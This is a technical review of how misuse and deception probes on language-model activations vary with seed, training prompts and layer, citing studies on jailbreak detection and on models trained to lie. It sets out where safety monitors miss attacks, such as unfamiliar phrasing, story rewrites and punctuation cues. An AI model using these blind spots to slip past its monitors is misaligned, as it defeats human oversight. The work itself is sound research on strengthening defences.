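Suppose the intent probe and the word probe from the earlier example have weights (2, 0) and (0, 2). Both probes, and their midpoint (1, 1), score every harmful training request 2 and every harmless one 0. But the squared length of the weights is 4 for each of the two probes and 2 for the midpoint, so regularised logistic regression divides the weight equally between intent and words, whatever the seed.

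The argument holds only for a fixed training set. If the seed also changes the split, each training set has its own optimum, and these optima can be far apart. *When Words Are Safe But Actions Kill* (2026), a paper on jailbreaks of AI systems that control robots, tested this by repeatedly dividing 300 unsafe prompts at random into groups of 113 and 187, then training a regularised probe to separate each group from the same safe prompts. The two probes' weight vectors were about 60 degrees apart on average. This angle probably overstates the effect of an ordinary new split, because the two groups shared no unsafe prompts, whereas two random training sets that each use 80% of the data share most of their prompts.

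Training must also run long enough to reach the optimum, and Kramár and colleagues may not have trained their Gemini probes for long enough. They used 1,000 steps, a learning rate of 0.0001 and a weight decay (a form of the penalty) of 0.003. In the usual implementation, each step shrinks the weights by a fraction equal to the learning rate times the weight decay. This adds up to about 0.03% over the whole run, so the penalty removes almost none of the random starting weights.

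Kramár and colleagues also tried their training method on public datasets about topics such as ethics and truthfulness, using activations from the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. For the linear probe, the best of 100 seeds beat the median seed by 0.014 AUROC, the largest gain of any probe design. If there had been a single optimum and every training run had reached it, the gain would have been zero. The linear probe's median AUROC was only 0.814, compared with 0.944 for logistic regression in earlier work. The researchers attribute the low score to training settings tuned for much larger probes. So if linear probes vary with the seed on a fixed training set, a developer should first check that training has finished.

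### Why more complex probes can end in different places

A multilayer probe passes each activation through one or more layers of simple units before it computes a score. An attention probe learns how much each token counts toward the score. The midpoint argument fails for both because some of their weights multiply each other.

The smallest example has two weights, $a$ and $u$, and gives an input $x$ the score $a\cdot u\cdot x$. Setting both weights to 2 multiplies the input by 4, and so does setting both to −2. But halfway between these settings both weights are 0, and every input scores 0. Two equally good solutions can have a much worse setting between them, and training that starts near one may never reach the other. The two solutions here give identical scores, but two solutions in a larger probe can agree on the training prompts and differ elsewhere.

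Attention probes trained with different seeds could end up relying on different tokens. Suppose that the phrase "How can I make" and the word "counterfeit" each separate harmful from harmless prompts in the training data. During training, each token influences the updates to the token-scoring weights in proportion to the attention it already receives. A probe that happens to start with more attention on the phrase may therefore come to rely on it, while a probe with another seed relies on "counterfeit". The two probes would then disagree about "How can I make passable twenty pound notes?", which contains the phrase but not the word.

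*The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* reports how much each source of randomness matters for neural networks in general. The researchers trained pools of 100 networks that differed only in their initial weights, only in the order of their training examples, or only in dropout, which switches off random units during training. In another pool, all three varied.

On three datasets of numerical features, the researchers used networks with two hidden layers, which resemble a multilayer probe more closely than the study's image networks do. Varying the initial weights generally caused the most disagreement, and varying everything at once gave about the same ambiguity. Varying the initial weights also tended to leave the fewest models in the equally accurate set. Since a smaller set usually has lower ambiguity, the comparison may understate the effect of initial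 weights.

The sources differed less on images. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, ambiguity reached about 50% among networks whose accuracy was around 86% and typically varied by less than half a point. This shows that networks with nearly identical accuracy can conflict on many inputs, but the figure is not an estimate for misuse probes, because these networks chose among ten categories and were tested on familiar data.

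### One hundred seeds for each Gemini probe

Kramár and colleagues trained probes for real misuse, using 100 seeds for each design. The training set had 3,175 examples: 1,928 short cyberattack requests, 1,206 short harmless prompts and 41 attacks that unfold over several turns. The seed set the initial weights. It did not affect the order of examples, because each training step used all of them at once.

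Their validation data, used to choose thresholds and seeds, contained only short attacks and short harmless prompts unrelated to coding. The test data were much broader. Their ordinary short harmless prompts were all about coding, and they also included hard negatives, conversations, known jailbreaks, attacks rewritten as stories, and prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The training data also lacked the jailbreaks, stories and very long prompts. The sweep therefore tests how well performance on familiar inputs identifies the seed that will do best on unfamiliar ones.

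To compare seeds, the researchers used a weighted average of error rates. False positives on ordinary traffic had a weight of 50, missed attacks 5, and false positives on hard negatives 2. With only two kinds of validation data, the validation loss becomes

$$L=\frac{50\times\text{false-positive rate}+5\times(1-\text{recall})}{55}$$

For each seed they chose the threshold that minimised this loss, and for each design they kept the seed with the lowest result. The test loss is a similar average over all the test sets. Four of the ten designs had these test losses:

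| Probe design | Seed with median validation loss | Seed with lowest validation loss | Best seed on the test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over tokens | 0.064 | 0.062 | 0.061 |
| Linear, peak of a moving average | 0.084 | 0.086 | 0.047 |
| Attention over the whole prompt | 0.038 | 0.035 | 0.018 |
| Attention within short windows | 0.027 | 0.026 | 0.022 |

Across all ten designs, choosing the best validation seed instead of the median one cut the test loss by 0.008 on average, with a median cut of 0.003. Changing the probe design had a much larger effect. Choosing the best seed on the test data would have cut the loss by about 0.021 on average, so selecting on validation data achieved only about a third of the possible gain. Some of the remaining gain is luck, but Kramár and colleagues think a better mix of validation data might bring the chosen seed closer to the best one.

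The researchers trained both linear probes in the same way and changed the pooling for the moving-average probe only afterwards. The choice of seed made very little difference when the probe averaged over tokens, but a much larger one when it took the highest point of a moving average. This is probably because the peak depends on one short stretch of text, and a prompt of 900,000 tokens has many places where slightly different weights could produce a high score.

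### Equal losses, unknown disagreement

These losses don't show how often two seeds disagree about a particular prompt. For example, three hypothetical probes would each have a validation loss of about 0.018: one that flags 2% of ordinary traffic and catches every attack, one that flags 1% and misses 10% of attacks, and one that flags no ordinary traffic but misses 20% of attacks. They would tie in the seed sweep even though their recalls range from 80% to 100%.

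Even probes with equal recall could miss different attacks. The short-window attention probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further experiments missed 42% of the attacks rewritten as stories. A probe trained with a second seed that missed the same share could disagree with it on 0% to 85% of those attacks. On the known jailbreaks, where the selected probe missed 2.4%, the range is only 0% to 4.8%.

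Probes can disagree even when the standard deviation of their accuracy across seeds is zero. *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026) reports the accuracy of syntax probes, which detect grammatical structure, for three seeds on seven language models. The standard deviation ranged from 0 to 0.064, and was zero for the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.2-1B, where every seed scored 62.5%. Those three probes may have given identical answers, but any two of them could also have disagreed on as many as 75% of the test items.

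### Seed effects on familiar and unfamiliar data

Seeds can matter much more when the training data do not match the test. Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, studied probes that predict whether a language model's answer is correct. Their evaluation framework, ProbeDrift, keeps the test questions the same while the training data become less and less similar to them. Its score is 1 for a perfect ranking of answers by reliability and 0 for a ranking no better than chance. The researchers trained multilayer probes on Llama-3.1-8B with five seeds and tested them on science questions. The table gives the average score, with the standard deviation across seeds in brackets:

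| Training data | Probe on the middle layer | Probe on the final layer |
|---|---|---|
| Same dataset as the test | 0.62 (0.03) | 0.57 (0.03) |
| Several other datasets, including similar tasks | 0.51 (0.07) | 0.08 (0.12) |
| Only different tasks | 0.29 (0.10) | −0.02 (0.18) |

The standard deviation rose about threefold for the middle-layer probe and sixfold for the final-layer probe. Five seeds give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, but a sixfold rise is too large to plausibly be due to chance. Differences in threshold cannot explain the rise, because the score depends only on how a probe ranks the answers, so the seeds must have produced different rankings.

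A single seed could be quite misleading here. The final-layer probe in the main experiments, trained only on different tasks, scored −0.33, compared with a five-seed average of −0.02. Averaging over several test sets also hides some of the variation. For the middle-layer probe trained on different tasks, the standard deviation fell from 0.10 on the science questions to 0.05 when Stacey and colleagues averaged over three datasets.

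*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) also probes for correct answers and reports a similar contrast, although its seeds changed the train-test split. On familiar data, the standard deviation of AUROC across seeds was below 0.02 for 10 of 11 language models. It rose to about 0.20 for two of the models when the probes were tested on another dataset.

However, we can't infer how many verdicts change from greater variation in scores. Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024) counted the verdicts directly in *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, an older study of toxicity classifiers. They fine-tuned a version of RoBERTa, a small language model, 40 times to detect toxic text. Fine-tuning, unlike probe training, adjusts the language model itself. The seed set the order of the training data and the initial weights of the final classification layer.

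The researchers kept the 35 classifiers that performed close enough to a public reference model. Across four datasets, at least two of the 35 disagreed on 34.2% of texts, and an average pair disagreed on 8.3%. For a second type of classifier, they kept 16 of 20 seeds. At least two of those 16 disagreed on 23.9% of texts, and an average pair disagreed on 6.9%.

The large gap between 34.2% and 8.3% means that most contested texts had a clear majority. On a contested text, an average pair of classifiers disagreed about a quarter of the time, as they would in a 30-to-5 split. Ambiguity doesn't explain all of the conflicts, since the classifiers sometimes disagreed even when human annotators were unanimous.

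Disagreement between seeds rose surprisingly little on unfamiliar text. The reference model's accuracy was 83.4% on ToxiGen, the training dataset, and 58.1% on DynaHate, which people built to challenge toxicity classifiers. Average disagreement between two seeds was 6.8% on ToxiGen and 8.4% on DynaHate. The following estimates assume that the retrained classifiers were about as accurate as the reference model. Two classifiers with independent errors would have disagreed on about 28% of the ToxiGen texts and 49% of the DynaHate texts, far more than was observed. Most of the failures on DynaHate were therefore shared. Switching from one seed to another would have corrected only about a tenth of the first classifier's errors on DynaHate, compared with about a fifth on ToxiGen.

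This suggests that a new seed can't be relied on to fix a failing detector. But all 40 classifiers started from the same pretrained language model, with new random weights only in the final layer, which may have kept them unusually similar. Multilayer and attention probes start with every weight random, although they all read the same activations. The ProbeDrift results show that such probes can rank unfamiliar inputs quite differently. It is unclear whether a similar divergence would change many verdicts on novel misuse attempts.

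### How much disagreement is just numerical noise

A seed effect is meaningful only if two seeds disagree more often than a probe disagrees with itself. Khatri found that rounding differences changed 0.076% of verdicts for probes that read the prompt, which is a useful noise floor. If two seeds disagreed on 2% of prompts, that would be about 26 times that rate.

The noise was much greater when the language model wrote different text in the two runs. With a common 16-bit number format, changing only the number of prompts processed together led to a different 20th output token in 25% of cases. Among all the cases where the text diverged, 12.9% of verdicts changed at that position, compared with 0.15% where the text stayed the same. With more precise 32-bit numbers, changing the number of prompts changed none of 201,960 verdicts.

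The 12.9% disagreement is higher than the 8.3% between the toxicity classifiers, but the tasks were too different for a direct comparison. Unless each prompt has a single stored answer, a developer could easily mistake a change in the model's text for an effect of the seed.

These rates may be higher for misuse probes. Khatri measured them on sentiment and spam, and expects safety probes to be more sensitive because they operate at low false-positive rates and on harder cases, which lie closer to the threshold. Khatri also trained every probe with the same seed, so the results don't show how the noise compares with the effect of changing the seed. To measure the noise, a developer can compute the activations for a set of attacks twice and run one probe on both copies. Running probes trained with different seeds on one of those copies then measures the effect of the seed.

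## Varying the training prompts

A developer can change a probe's training prompts in three ways. The first is to draw a new sample from the same sources. The second is to use a different source, such as another public collection of harmful requests, which covers the same concept with different topics and phrasing. The third is to add counterexamples that weaken a coincidental correlation in the data, such as harmless requests worded like attacks. Any of these changes can make the probe rely on different features without changing its in-distribution accuracy.

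### A fresh sample from the same sources

Suppose two rules could explain the labels in a dataset, one based on phrasing and one on harmful intent. The phrasing rule gets 1% of prompts wrong because a few harmless prompts sound like attacks. The intent rule gets 2% wrong because the annotators made some mistakes. In a sample of 500 prompts, the phrasing rule makes about 5 errors on average and the intent rule about 10, but in about 8% of samples the intent rule makes fewer errors by chance. A training procedure that picked the rule with fewer errors would return an intent probe for those samples and a phrasing probe for most of the others. On held-out data, the intent probe would score 98% and the phrasing probe 99%, a difference that is easy to miss with a few hundred test prompts.

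With 5,000 prompts, the intent rule almost never beats the phrasing rule, so nearly every sample gives a phrasing probe. The probes now agree, but they all miss attacks with unfamiliar phrasing. More data from the same sources can therefore replace disagreement with a failure that all the probes share. Real probes combine cues instead of choosing one, but chance differences between samples affect the mix in the same way.

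This effect could be measured directly by retraining a misuse probe on many samples of prompts and counting how many of its classifications of novel attacks change. Nobody appears to have published that experiment.

The nearest equivalent is a chemistry study by Prastalo and Jablonka (2026), *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning*. They trained small neural networks on nine datasets to predict properties of molecules, such as toxicity. For each dataset, they kept the test molecules fixed and trained ten networks, each on a bootstrap sample of the training molecules. Two such samples share about 40% of their molecules. On average, two networks differed in accuracy by only 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points, depending on the dataset, but disagreed on 8.0% to 21.8% of the test molecules. Different starting weights may explain some of this disagreement, but averaging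 five networks with different starting weights did not consistently reduce it, which suggests that the training data mattered more.

Misuse probes make too few errors on familiar prompts to disagree this much, whereas the chemistry networks were wrong on 13% to 28% of the test molecules. Probes often make far more errors on novel attacks, so they could disagree this much there.

Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, retrained truth probes on 21 language models after relabelling some fictional or invented statements as true. They counted how many real truths the probes no longer classified as true. These verdicts changed after relabelling, which alters the concept the probe learns, whereas drawing a new training sample does not. Khatri recommends judging activation monitors by their agreement on individual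 examples instead of their overall accuracy, but tested only numerical noise, not new training samples.

### A new source for the same concept

When the training prompts come from a new source, the held-out prompts do too, so a probe can learn that source's quirks and still score well in distribution. *False Sense of Security* (Wang et al., final version July 2026) contains a comparison of this kind, although the researchers designed it to show poor generalisation, not disagreement.

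The harmful prompts came from seven public collections: AdvBench, BeaverTailsEval, ForbiddenQuestions, HarmBench, JailbreakBench, MaliciousInstruct and StrongReject. The harmless prompts came from two instruction datasets, Alpaca and Dolly, and two question datasets, SimpleQA and NaturalQuestions. Each source supplied at most 500 prompts. Every probe read the activation of the prompt's last token at the language model's final layer.

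For each of seven language models, Wang and colleagues trained one probe on Alpaca and BeaverTailsEval and another on Alpaca and ForbiddenQuestions. They then tested both on three datasets that neither had seen. In the table, the first number in each cell is for the BeaverTailsEval probe and the second is for the ForbiddenQuestions probe:

| Language model | In-distribution accuracy | HarmBench attacks flagged | AdvBench attacks flagged | Harmless Dolly prompts flagged |
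|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 99.6%, 98.8% | 29.5%, 7.5% | 34.2%, 11.9% | 15.4%, 9.4% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 100.0%, 99.4% | 16.5%, 0.0% | 21.7%, 1.2% | 20.8%, 10.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.5%, 99.4% | 29.0%, 7.5% | 41.7%, 15.2% | 14.0%, 5.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 99.6%, 99.4% | 13.0%, 0.5% | 16.7%, 0.4% | 14.4%, 5.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.2%, 99.4% | 10.5%, 0.5% | 12.1%, 1.5% | 18.6%, 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.6%, 99.4% | 30.5%, 2.0% | 43.4%, 2.3% | 16.0%, 11.0% |
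| Qwen2.5-72B | 99.6%, 99.4% | 21.0%, 2.5% | 36.2%, 6.9% | 12.4%, 5.2% |

Both probes miss more than half of the attacks in every row, so most of the failure is shared. But the gaps between their recalls imply that they also disagree on at least 10% to 29% of HarmBench and 11% to 41% of AdvBench, depending on the language model. For Qwen2.5-14B, the disagreement rate on AdvBench must be between 41% and 46%, given the two recalls. In distribution, the two probes in each pair score within about a percentage point of each other.

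Thresholds probably explain some of the disagreement, because the BeaverTailsEval probes also flagged more harmless prompts. But thresholds are not the main problem. Nine of the 14 probes flagged a larger share of the harmless Dolly prompts than of the HarmBench attacks, so changing their thresholds would not have made them useful.

*Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026) reports how probe performance varied with both the prompt used to generate the training data and the random draw of that data. For each of six test sets, Claude wrote five prompts, and another model used each prompt to write 600 training conversations. The gap in AUROC between the best and worst prompts was 0.01 to 0.23, depending on the test set. Across repeated random draws from the same 600 conversations, the standard deviation was only 0.004 to 0.016. These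 standard deviations understate the effect of a fresh sample, because each draw used 590 of the 600 conversations and so the draws were nearly identical. The gap of 0.23 also came from a probe for whether a reply follows the user's instruction, not for harm.

Deception probes show a similar pattern. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained 2,000 probes on factual statements that followed an instruction either to be honest or to deceive. The choice of instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variance in AUROC, while the choice of factual statements explained 2.5%. On a second language model, the shares were 71.0% and 4.5%. These shares depend on how widely the researchers varied each factor, but they suggest that the contrast between the two classes matters much more than their shared subject matter.

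### Which cues the prompts teach

Wang and colleagues first compared their probes with naive Bayes classifiers to find out what the probes had learned. These simple classifiers count single words, pairs or triples of words, and have no access to a language model's activations. The classifiers still reached 84% to 100% in-distribution accuracy, mostly above 95%. Like Wu and Wei's word-only predictions, this result shows that a high in-distribution score is little evidence of what a probe has learned.

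The next test, in which GPT-4o turned "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread" and then rephrased the result, separated harm from phrasing. These were the shares of correct verdicts for prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench:

| Language model | Source | Original harmful prompts | Harmless content, same phrasing | Harmless content, new phrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | AdvBench | 99.0% | 24.4% | 82.7% |
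| Gemma-3-4B | HarmBench | 98.6% | 24.5% | 90.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | AdvBench | 99.5% | 20.6% | 96.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HarmBench | 99.3% | 21.0% | 98.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | AdvBench | 99.5% | 26.4% | 99.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | HarmBench | 99.5% | 36.5% | 100.0% |

The last two columns differ only in phrasing, which was one of the two cues the probes had learned. The other was alarming vocabulary.

These tests explain why the probes raise false alarms but only partly explain why they miss attacks. Wang and colleagues did not rephrase the harmful prompts while keeping them harmful. The probes may have missed HarmBench attacks because of unfamiliar phrasing, unfamiliar topics or both.

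When asked directly whether prompts were safe, three of the language models classified 96.5% to 99.8% of the AdvBench and HarmBench prompts correctly. However, a model may compute that judgement only when asked, so a better probe might not find the same information in the activations from an ordinary request.

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) gives more direct evidence that a probe's features depend on the data it was trained on. The training data came from 18 datasets of harmless prompts, harmful requests, jailbreaks and prompt injections (malicious instructions hidden in text that a model processes). Many of the datasets are entirely harmful or entirely harmless, so a probe can often predict the label from features that identify the dataset. Such features are present, since a separate classifier identified the source dataset from the activations 89.1% of the time.

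Fomin then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that re-expresses activations as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. In a probe trained on these features, 14 of the 50 with the largest weights lost at least half their weight when Fomin removed one of the datasets, and one kept only 3%. Deleting all 14 changed the overall AUROC on unseen datasets by only 0.1 points, because other features carried much of the same information. A probe can therefore come to rely on different features with almost no change in its overall score.

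### Adding examples that break a coincidence

Held-out prompts usually contain the same coincidence as the training prompts, so a probe that has learned the coincidence and a probe trained on counterexamples can both classify them correctly. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows this unusually clearly, though for truthfulness rather than misuse.

The study uses a simple game. A prompt gives a language model a secret bit, either 0 or 1. The model should report the bit truthfully to an ally and report the opposite to a rival. A probe then tries to read the secret bit from the model's activations just before it answers. There are four possible cases:

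| Listener | Secret bit | Answer the game calls for |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

Suppose a researcher trains the probe only on conversations with allies. The labels are the secret bits, but in these conversations the secret bit always equals the answer the game calls for. A second researcher who wanted to detect the answer would use the same activations and labels, and regularised logistic regression would return the same probe. The training data therefore can't determine whether it is a truth probe or an answer probe. Testing it on more ally conversations doesn't help, because the secret bit equals the answer there too. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. The earlier example of intent and alarming words has the same problem.

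In rival conversations, the secret bit and the answer are always opposites, so a probe that ranks two of these conversations correctly by one ranks them wrongly by the other. Its AUROCs for the secret bit and the answer must therefore add up to 1. A probe that tracks the answer will have an AUROC below 0.5 as a truth probe, even though its scores still contain information about the secret bit.

Training on conversations with both allies and rivals resolves the ambiguity, because a probe that follows the answer then gets the rival conversations wrong. Jayabahu tested this on a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model that had learned through reinforcement learning to lie to rivals. The model lied to them in every test conversation. Probes trained only on ally conversations averaged an AUROC of 0.006 on rival conversations across three training runs of the model, while probes trained on both kinds reached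 1.000 in all three.

This ambiguity does not always cause the same failure. Two other models had learned to give rivals the same answer whatever the secret bit was. Probes trained only on ally conversations scored 0.815 and 0.969 on these models, so they still mostly tracked the truth. The training labels were consistent with both readings, and something else about the models' activations determined which one the probe followed.

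The improvement from mixed training may come partly from having more data, since the mixed training set was about twice as large and Jayabahu did not compare sets of equal size. The secret bit also appeared in the prompt, so the successful probes may simply have read a stored copy of it. Finally, mixed training requires labelled examples of the deceptive case, and a developer preparing for a novel misuse attempt has no examples of that attempt yet.

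A second experiment by Jayabahu comes closer to the question of equally accurate probes. It used a single Llama-3.1-8B model and 15 versions of the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation. One probe was trained on ally conversations under a reference version, and another on ally conversations under a second version. Both correctly classified every held-out ally conversation under the second version. But on the same rival conversations, their AUROCs were 0.986 and 0.080, so the two probes must have ranked at least 90.6% of the pairs of conversations with different secret bits in opposite orders. This was the largest gap among the versions tested, so it doesn't show how much a change of training prompts usually matters.

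Developers can also search for counterexamples automatically. Checkervarty had one language model write conversations intended to fool a probe while another judged which label was correct. The conversations that fooled the probe went into the training data, each with a lightly edited version from the opposite class. When the attacking model also had a description of the test data, ten rounds of this raised average AUROC by 0.12 for instruction following and 0.05 for high-stakes situations, but by less than 0.01 for harmful replies. Most of the remaining errors on harmful replies came from one test set. An automatic search evidently can't be relied on to find the examples that would improve a probe's results on a particular test.

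### How far broader data can go

The argument for broader training data is that a feature that happens to correlate with harm in one source of prompts is unlikely to do so in twenty. A probe trained on all twenty should have to rely on something closer to harm itself. If so, probes trained on different broad datasets should also become more alike.

Checkervarty's main experiment supports part of this argument. It compares three concepts, each across four to six kinds of conversation: high-stakes situations, replies that could injure someone, and replies that follow the user's instruction. Checkervarty estimates how many training conversations a probe needs to reach half of its eventual improvement. When the training data matched the kind of conversation in the test, the median was only 7 to 11 for all three concepts, so by this measure no concept was much harder than the others.

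The concepts differed far more in coverage, or how well training a probe on one kind of conversation works for another. With a mixture of kinds, the median was 8 conversations for high-stakes situations, 18 for harmful replies and 117 for instruction following. When Checkervarty removed the matching kind from the training data, the probes kept 95% of their improvement for high-stakes situations, 90% for harmful replies and 67% for instruction following. With real conversations instead of synthetic ones, they kept 95%, 76% and 51%.

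A developer can estimate coverage without knowing anything about future traffic. The method is to train a probe on one kind of conversation and measure its AUROC, $T$, on the others. If the concept has $K$ kinds, a mixed dataset needs to be larger than a matching one by a factor of roughly

$$R=1+2(K-1)(1-T)$$

This estimate equals 1 when each kind fully covers the others and $K$ when each kind is useless for the others. For harmful replies, $K$ is 4 and $T$ is 0.86, which gives 1.84, close to the measured median of 2.1. The estimate was within a factor of two for 12 of 14 test sets with real conversations and 8 of 13 with synthetic ones.

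Misuse probes trained on a wider range of data did much better when we compare Fomin's results with those of Wang and colleagues. Both used Llama-3.1-8B and read the final layer at the end of the user's message. Wang and colleagues trained each probe on two datasets, while Fomin combined similar datasets into 17 and trained on all but the one used for testing. Recall on AdvBench was 15% to 42% with the narrow training data and 91% with the broad data. Recall on HarmBench was 8% to 29% with the narrow data and 43% with the broad data, and the false alarm rate on Dolly was 6% to 14% with the narrow data and 0.4% with the broad data. The wider range may not explain all of the improvement, because the classifiers also differed and Fomin had far more data.

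Even so, the broad probe missed 57% of HarmBench. Across all the datasets, AUROC fell from 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation to 0.912 when the test dataset was absent from training. Fomin tried seven standard remedies, such as reweighting the examples, but none came close to closing the gap. One remedy removed the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the dataset. This lowered overall accuracy by only 1.75 percentage points, but recall rose by 21.4 points on one set of prompt injections and fell by 34.4 points on another, so at least a third of the verdicts on the second set must have changed. Even probes trained on broad data can therefore have similar overall accuracy but treat a particular type of attack very differently.

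New attacks also keep appearing after training. For *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) collected jailbreaks and ordinary chatbot requests from ten months of 2023. They trained a text classifier on the first month and left it unchanged, and its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the following nine months. Retraining the classifier every week on its own predictions cut the miss rate from 4% to 0.3%, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

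That worked because most new jailbreaks resembled earlier ones. It fails for completely new attacks, because a classifier that misses an attack labels it harmless for the next round of training. The data contain only reusable jailbreaks written by people, and Piet and colleagues assumed that the attackers were not trying to evade the detector. A fixed detector would probably deteriorate faster against attackers who adapt.

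Kramár and colleagues similarly found that the Gemini probes needed both diverse training data and a suitable design to generalise well. Even then, jailbreaks and conversations with several turns caused problems, and their methods did not significantly reduce the success of attacks that adapt to the probe. Broadening the training data can also be expensive. Training directly on very long prompts raised their training costs more than tenfold.

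Broader training data is therefore worth having, and it probably removes most disagreement on the kinds of attack it covers, because accurate probes have little room to disagree. The evidence is much weaker for attacks outside the training data. The studies show that probes often miss these attacks, but they don't show how often two broadly trained probes miss different ones. With a small addition to Fomin's method, a researcher could measure this by holding out one attack dataset, training fifty probes on random resamples of the others, and counting the held-out prompts on which the probes disagree. Fomin reports that training a logistic regression probe with one dataset held out takes only minutes.

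## Varying the layer and the token positions read

A developer can also keep the training prompts fixed and change which activations the probe reads. In a language model with 32 layers, a 50-token prompt produces 1,600 activations, one for each token at each layer. Many ways of selecting or combining them give nearly the same in-distribution accuracy, even though they give the probe different information.

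### What each layer and token contains

Let $h_t^{l}$ be the activation of token $t$ after layer $l$. Each layer adds two terms to the activation it receives:

$$h_t^{l}=h_t^{l-1}+\text{Attn}_t^{l}+\text{MLP}_t^{l}$$

The first term, the attention output, brings in information from the token itself and the tokens before it. The second comes from a small neural network that processes each token separately. Researchers call the running total $h_t^l$ the residual stream, and most activation probes read it. A probe can instead read the attention output, which contains only what that layer gathered from the text.

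Before the first layer, an activation represents a single token, so a probe there can learn which words a prompt contains but not how they relate. By the middle layers, activations combine information from many tokens. The last layers are increasingly devoted to predicting the next token, which may make other information harder to read.

How much the choice of layer matters depends on what the probe is for. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026), probes for harmful behaviour had AUROCs between 0.75 and 0.95, which peaked around layers 32 to 48 and declined slightly in the final layers. AUROCs for probes of the models' self-assessments stayed above 0.9 from layer 8 onwards and barely varied.

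The choice of token matters because each token's activation depends only on that token and the ones before it. In "How to kill a Python process", the activation at "kill" cannot reflect the later words "Python process", but the activation at the last token can. A probe that takes the highest value over all tokens may therefore react to "kill" alone, while a last-token probe can use the whole question. In a long prompt, the highest-value probe may do better, since the activation at the last token may retain little information about a harmful sentence hundreds of tokens earlier.

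Averaging over all tokens has a different weakness, in that it dilutes high scores in long prompts. If ten tokens score 5 and the rest score 0, the average is 2.5 in a 20-token prompt but only 0.05 in a 1,000-token prompt.

Some tokens also carry misleading information or none at all. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, trained probes for deception, high-stakes situations and sycophancy on Llama-3.1-8B. In the high-stakes data, 53% of the tokens came from the chat template, the fixed text that marks where each message begins and ends. Bajwa and Poesio excluded these tokens because they were the same for both classes and diluted the average. For deception, they also excluded the system prompt, because it told the model to be "honest" or "deceptive" and a probe could have classified the examples from those words alone.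 The best pooling method and layer varied with the behaviour and the data.

The last token can also reveal the label. Harmful prompts in AdvBench all end with a full stop, while harmless ones in Alpaca usually don't. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026), a classifier using only the final punctuation reached an AUROC above 0.99. A last-token probe trained on the unedited prompts could score almost perfectly by detecting full stops, but it would then miss any attack that ended without one. Llorente-Saguer removed the punctuation before training.

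### How near-ties decide the layer

Developers usually train a probe at every layer and keep the one with the best validation score. *TRACE* (2026), a method for detecting harmful responses, chooses the layer with the highest average accuracy over five folds of the data, and takes the earlier layer if two tie. The selected layers in its three language models had accuracies of 83.4%, 84.0% and 86.2%, with reported uncertainties of 0.6 to 1.0 percentage points. In a second check on two of the models, with three seeds, each selected layer was within 0.25 points of the best one. The selected layers were good choices, but the data provide little evidence that they were better than the alternatives.

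Small validation sets make this problem worse. Llorente-Saguer selected layers by their AUROC on 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts. By a standard approximation, a true AUROC of 0.98 has a standard error of about 0.014 at that size, so its 95% interval extends almost 0.03 either way. Differences of a few thousandths are therefore very weak evidence that one layer is better than another, even when both are tested on the same prompts.

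The study covered 12 models with 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters, from four families. Each family had a base model, an instruction-tuned version and a version with its refusal behaviour removed. In three families, AUROC rose above 0.92 in the early layers and stayed high after that. Even so, the selection rule chose layer 10 for the base version of Qwen3.5 and layer 22 for the other two versions, in a model with 24 layers. The selected layer also changed with the way the probe read the prompt:

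| Instruction-tuned model | Layers in the model | Maximum over tokens, plain prompt | Maximum over tokens, chat template | Last token, plain prompt | Last token, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 24 | 22 | 20 | 14 | 12 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 24 | 22 | 18 | 16 | 18 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16 | 5 | 7 | 6 | 11 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 26 | 19 | 15 | 16 | 15 |

Qwen2.5 was the exception to the flat pattern across layers. With maximum pooling, its linear probes fell below an AUROC of 0.80 in layers 2 to 20. Validation scores can rule out such bad layers, but they are much less useful for choosing among the good ones.

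Changing the training data slightly can also move the selected layer. *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (2026) trained probes to detect harmful instructions to robots, each time leaving out a different task. The selected layer was always 14 for Llama-2, but for the robot-control model OFT it was 22, 15, 11, 24 or 21, depending on the omitted task.

These searches did not consider the earliest layers. When the researchers allowed every layer, the rule selected layers near the input for both robot-control models, where AUROC was 0.96 to 1.00. In four of OFT's five folds it selected layer 0, which contains only the token embeddings, so the probe could detect suspicious words but not how they combine. This limitation did not lower the validation score, because the words were enough to classify the validation prompts.

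Luck probably inflates the selected layer's score, as it does when the best of many probes is chosen. *PRISM* (2026), a study of language models that use software tools, warns against treating such a score as independent confirmation. Its validation data for one model contained only two unsafe responses. The study selected layers by averaging recall on unsafe responses and accuracy on the rest, so one changed verdict on an unsafe response would have moved a layer's score by 25 points.

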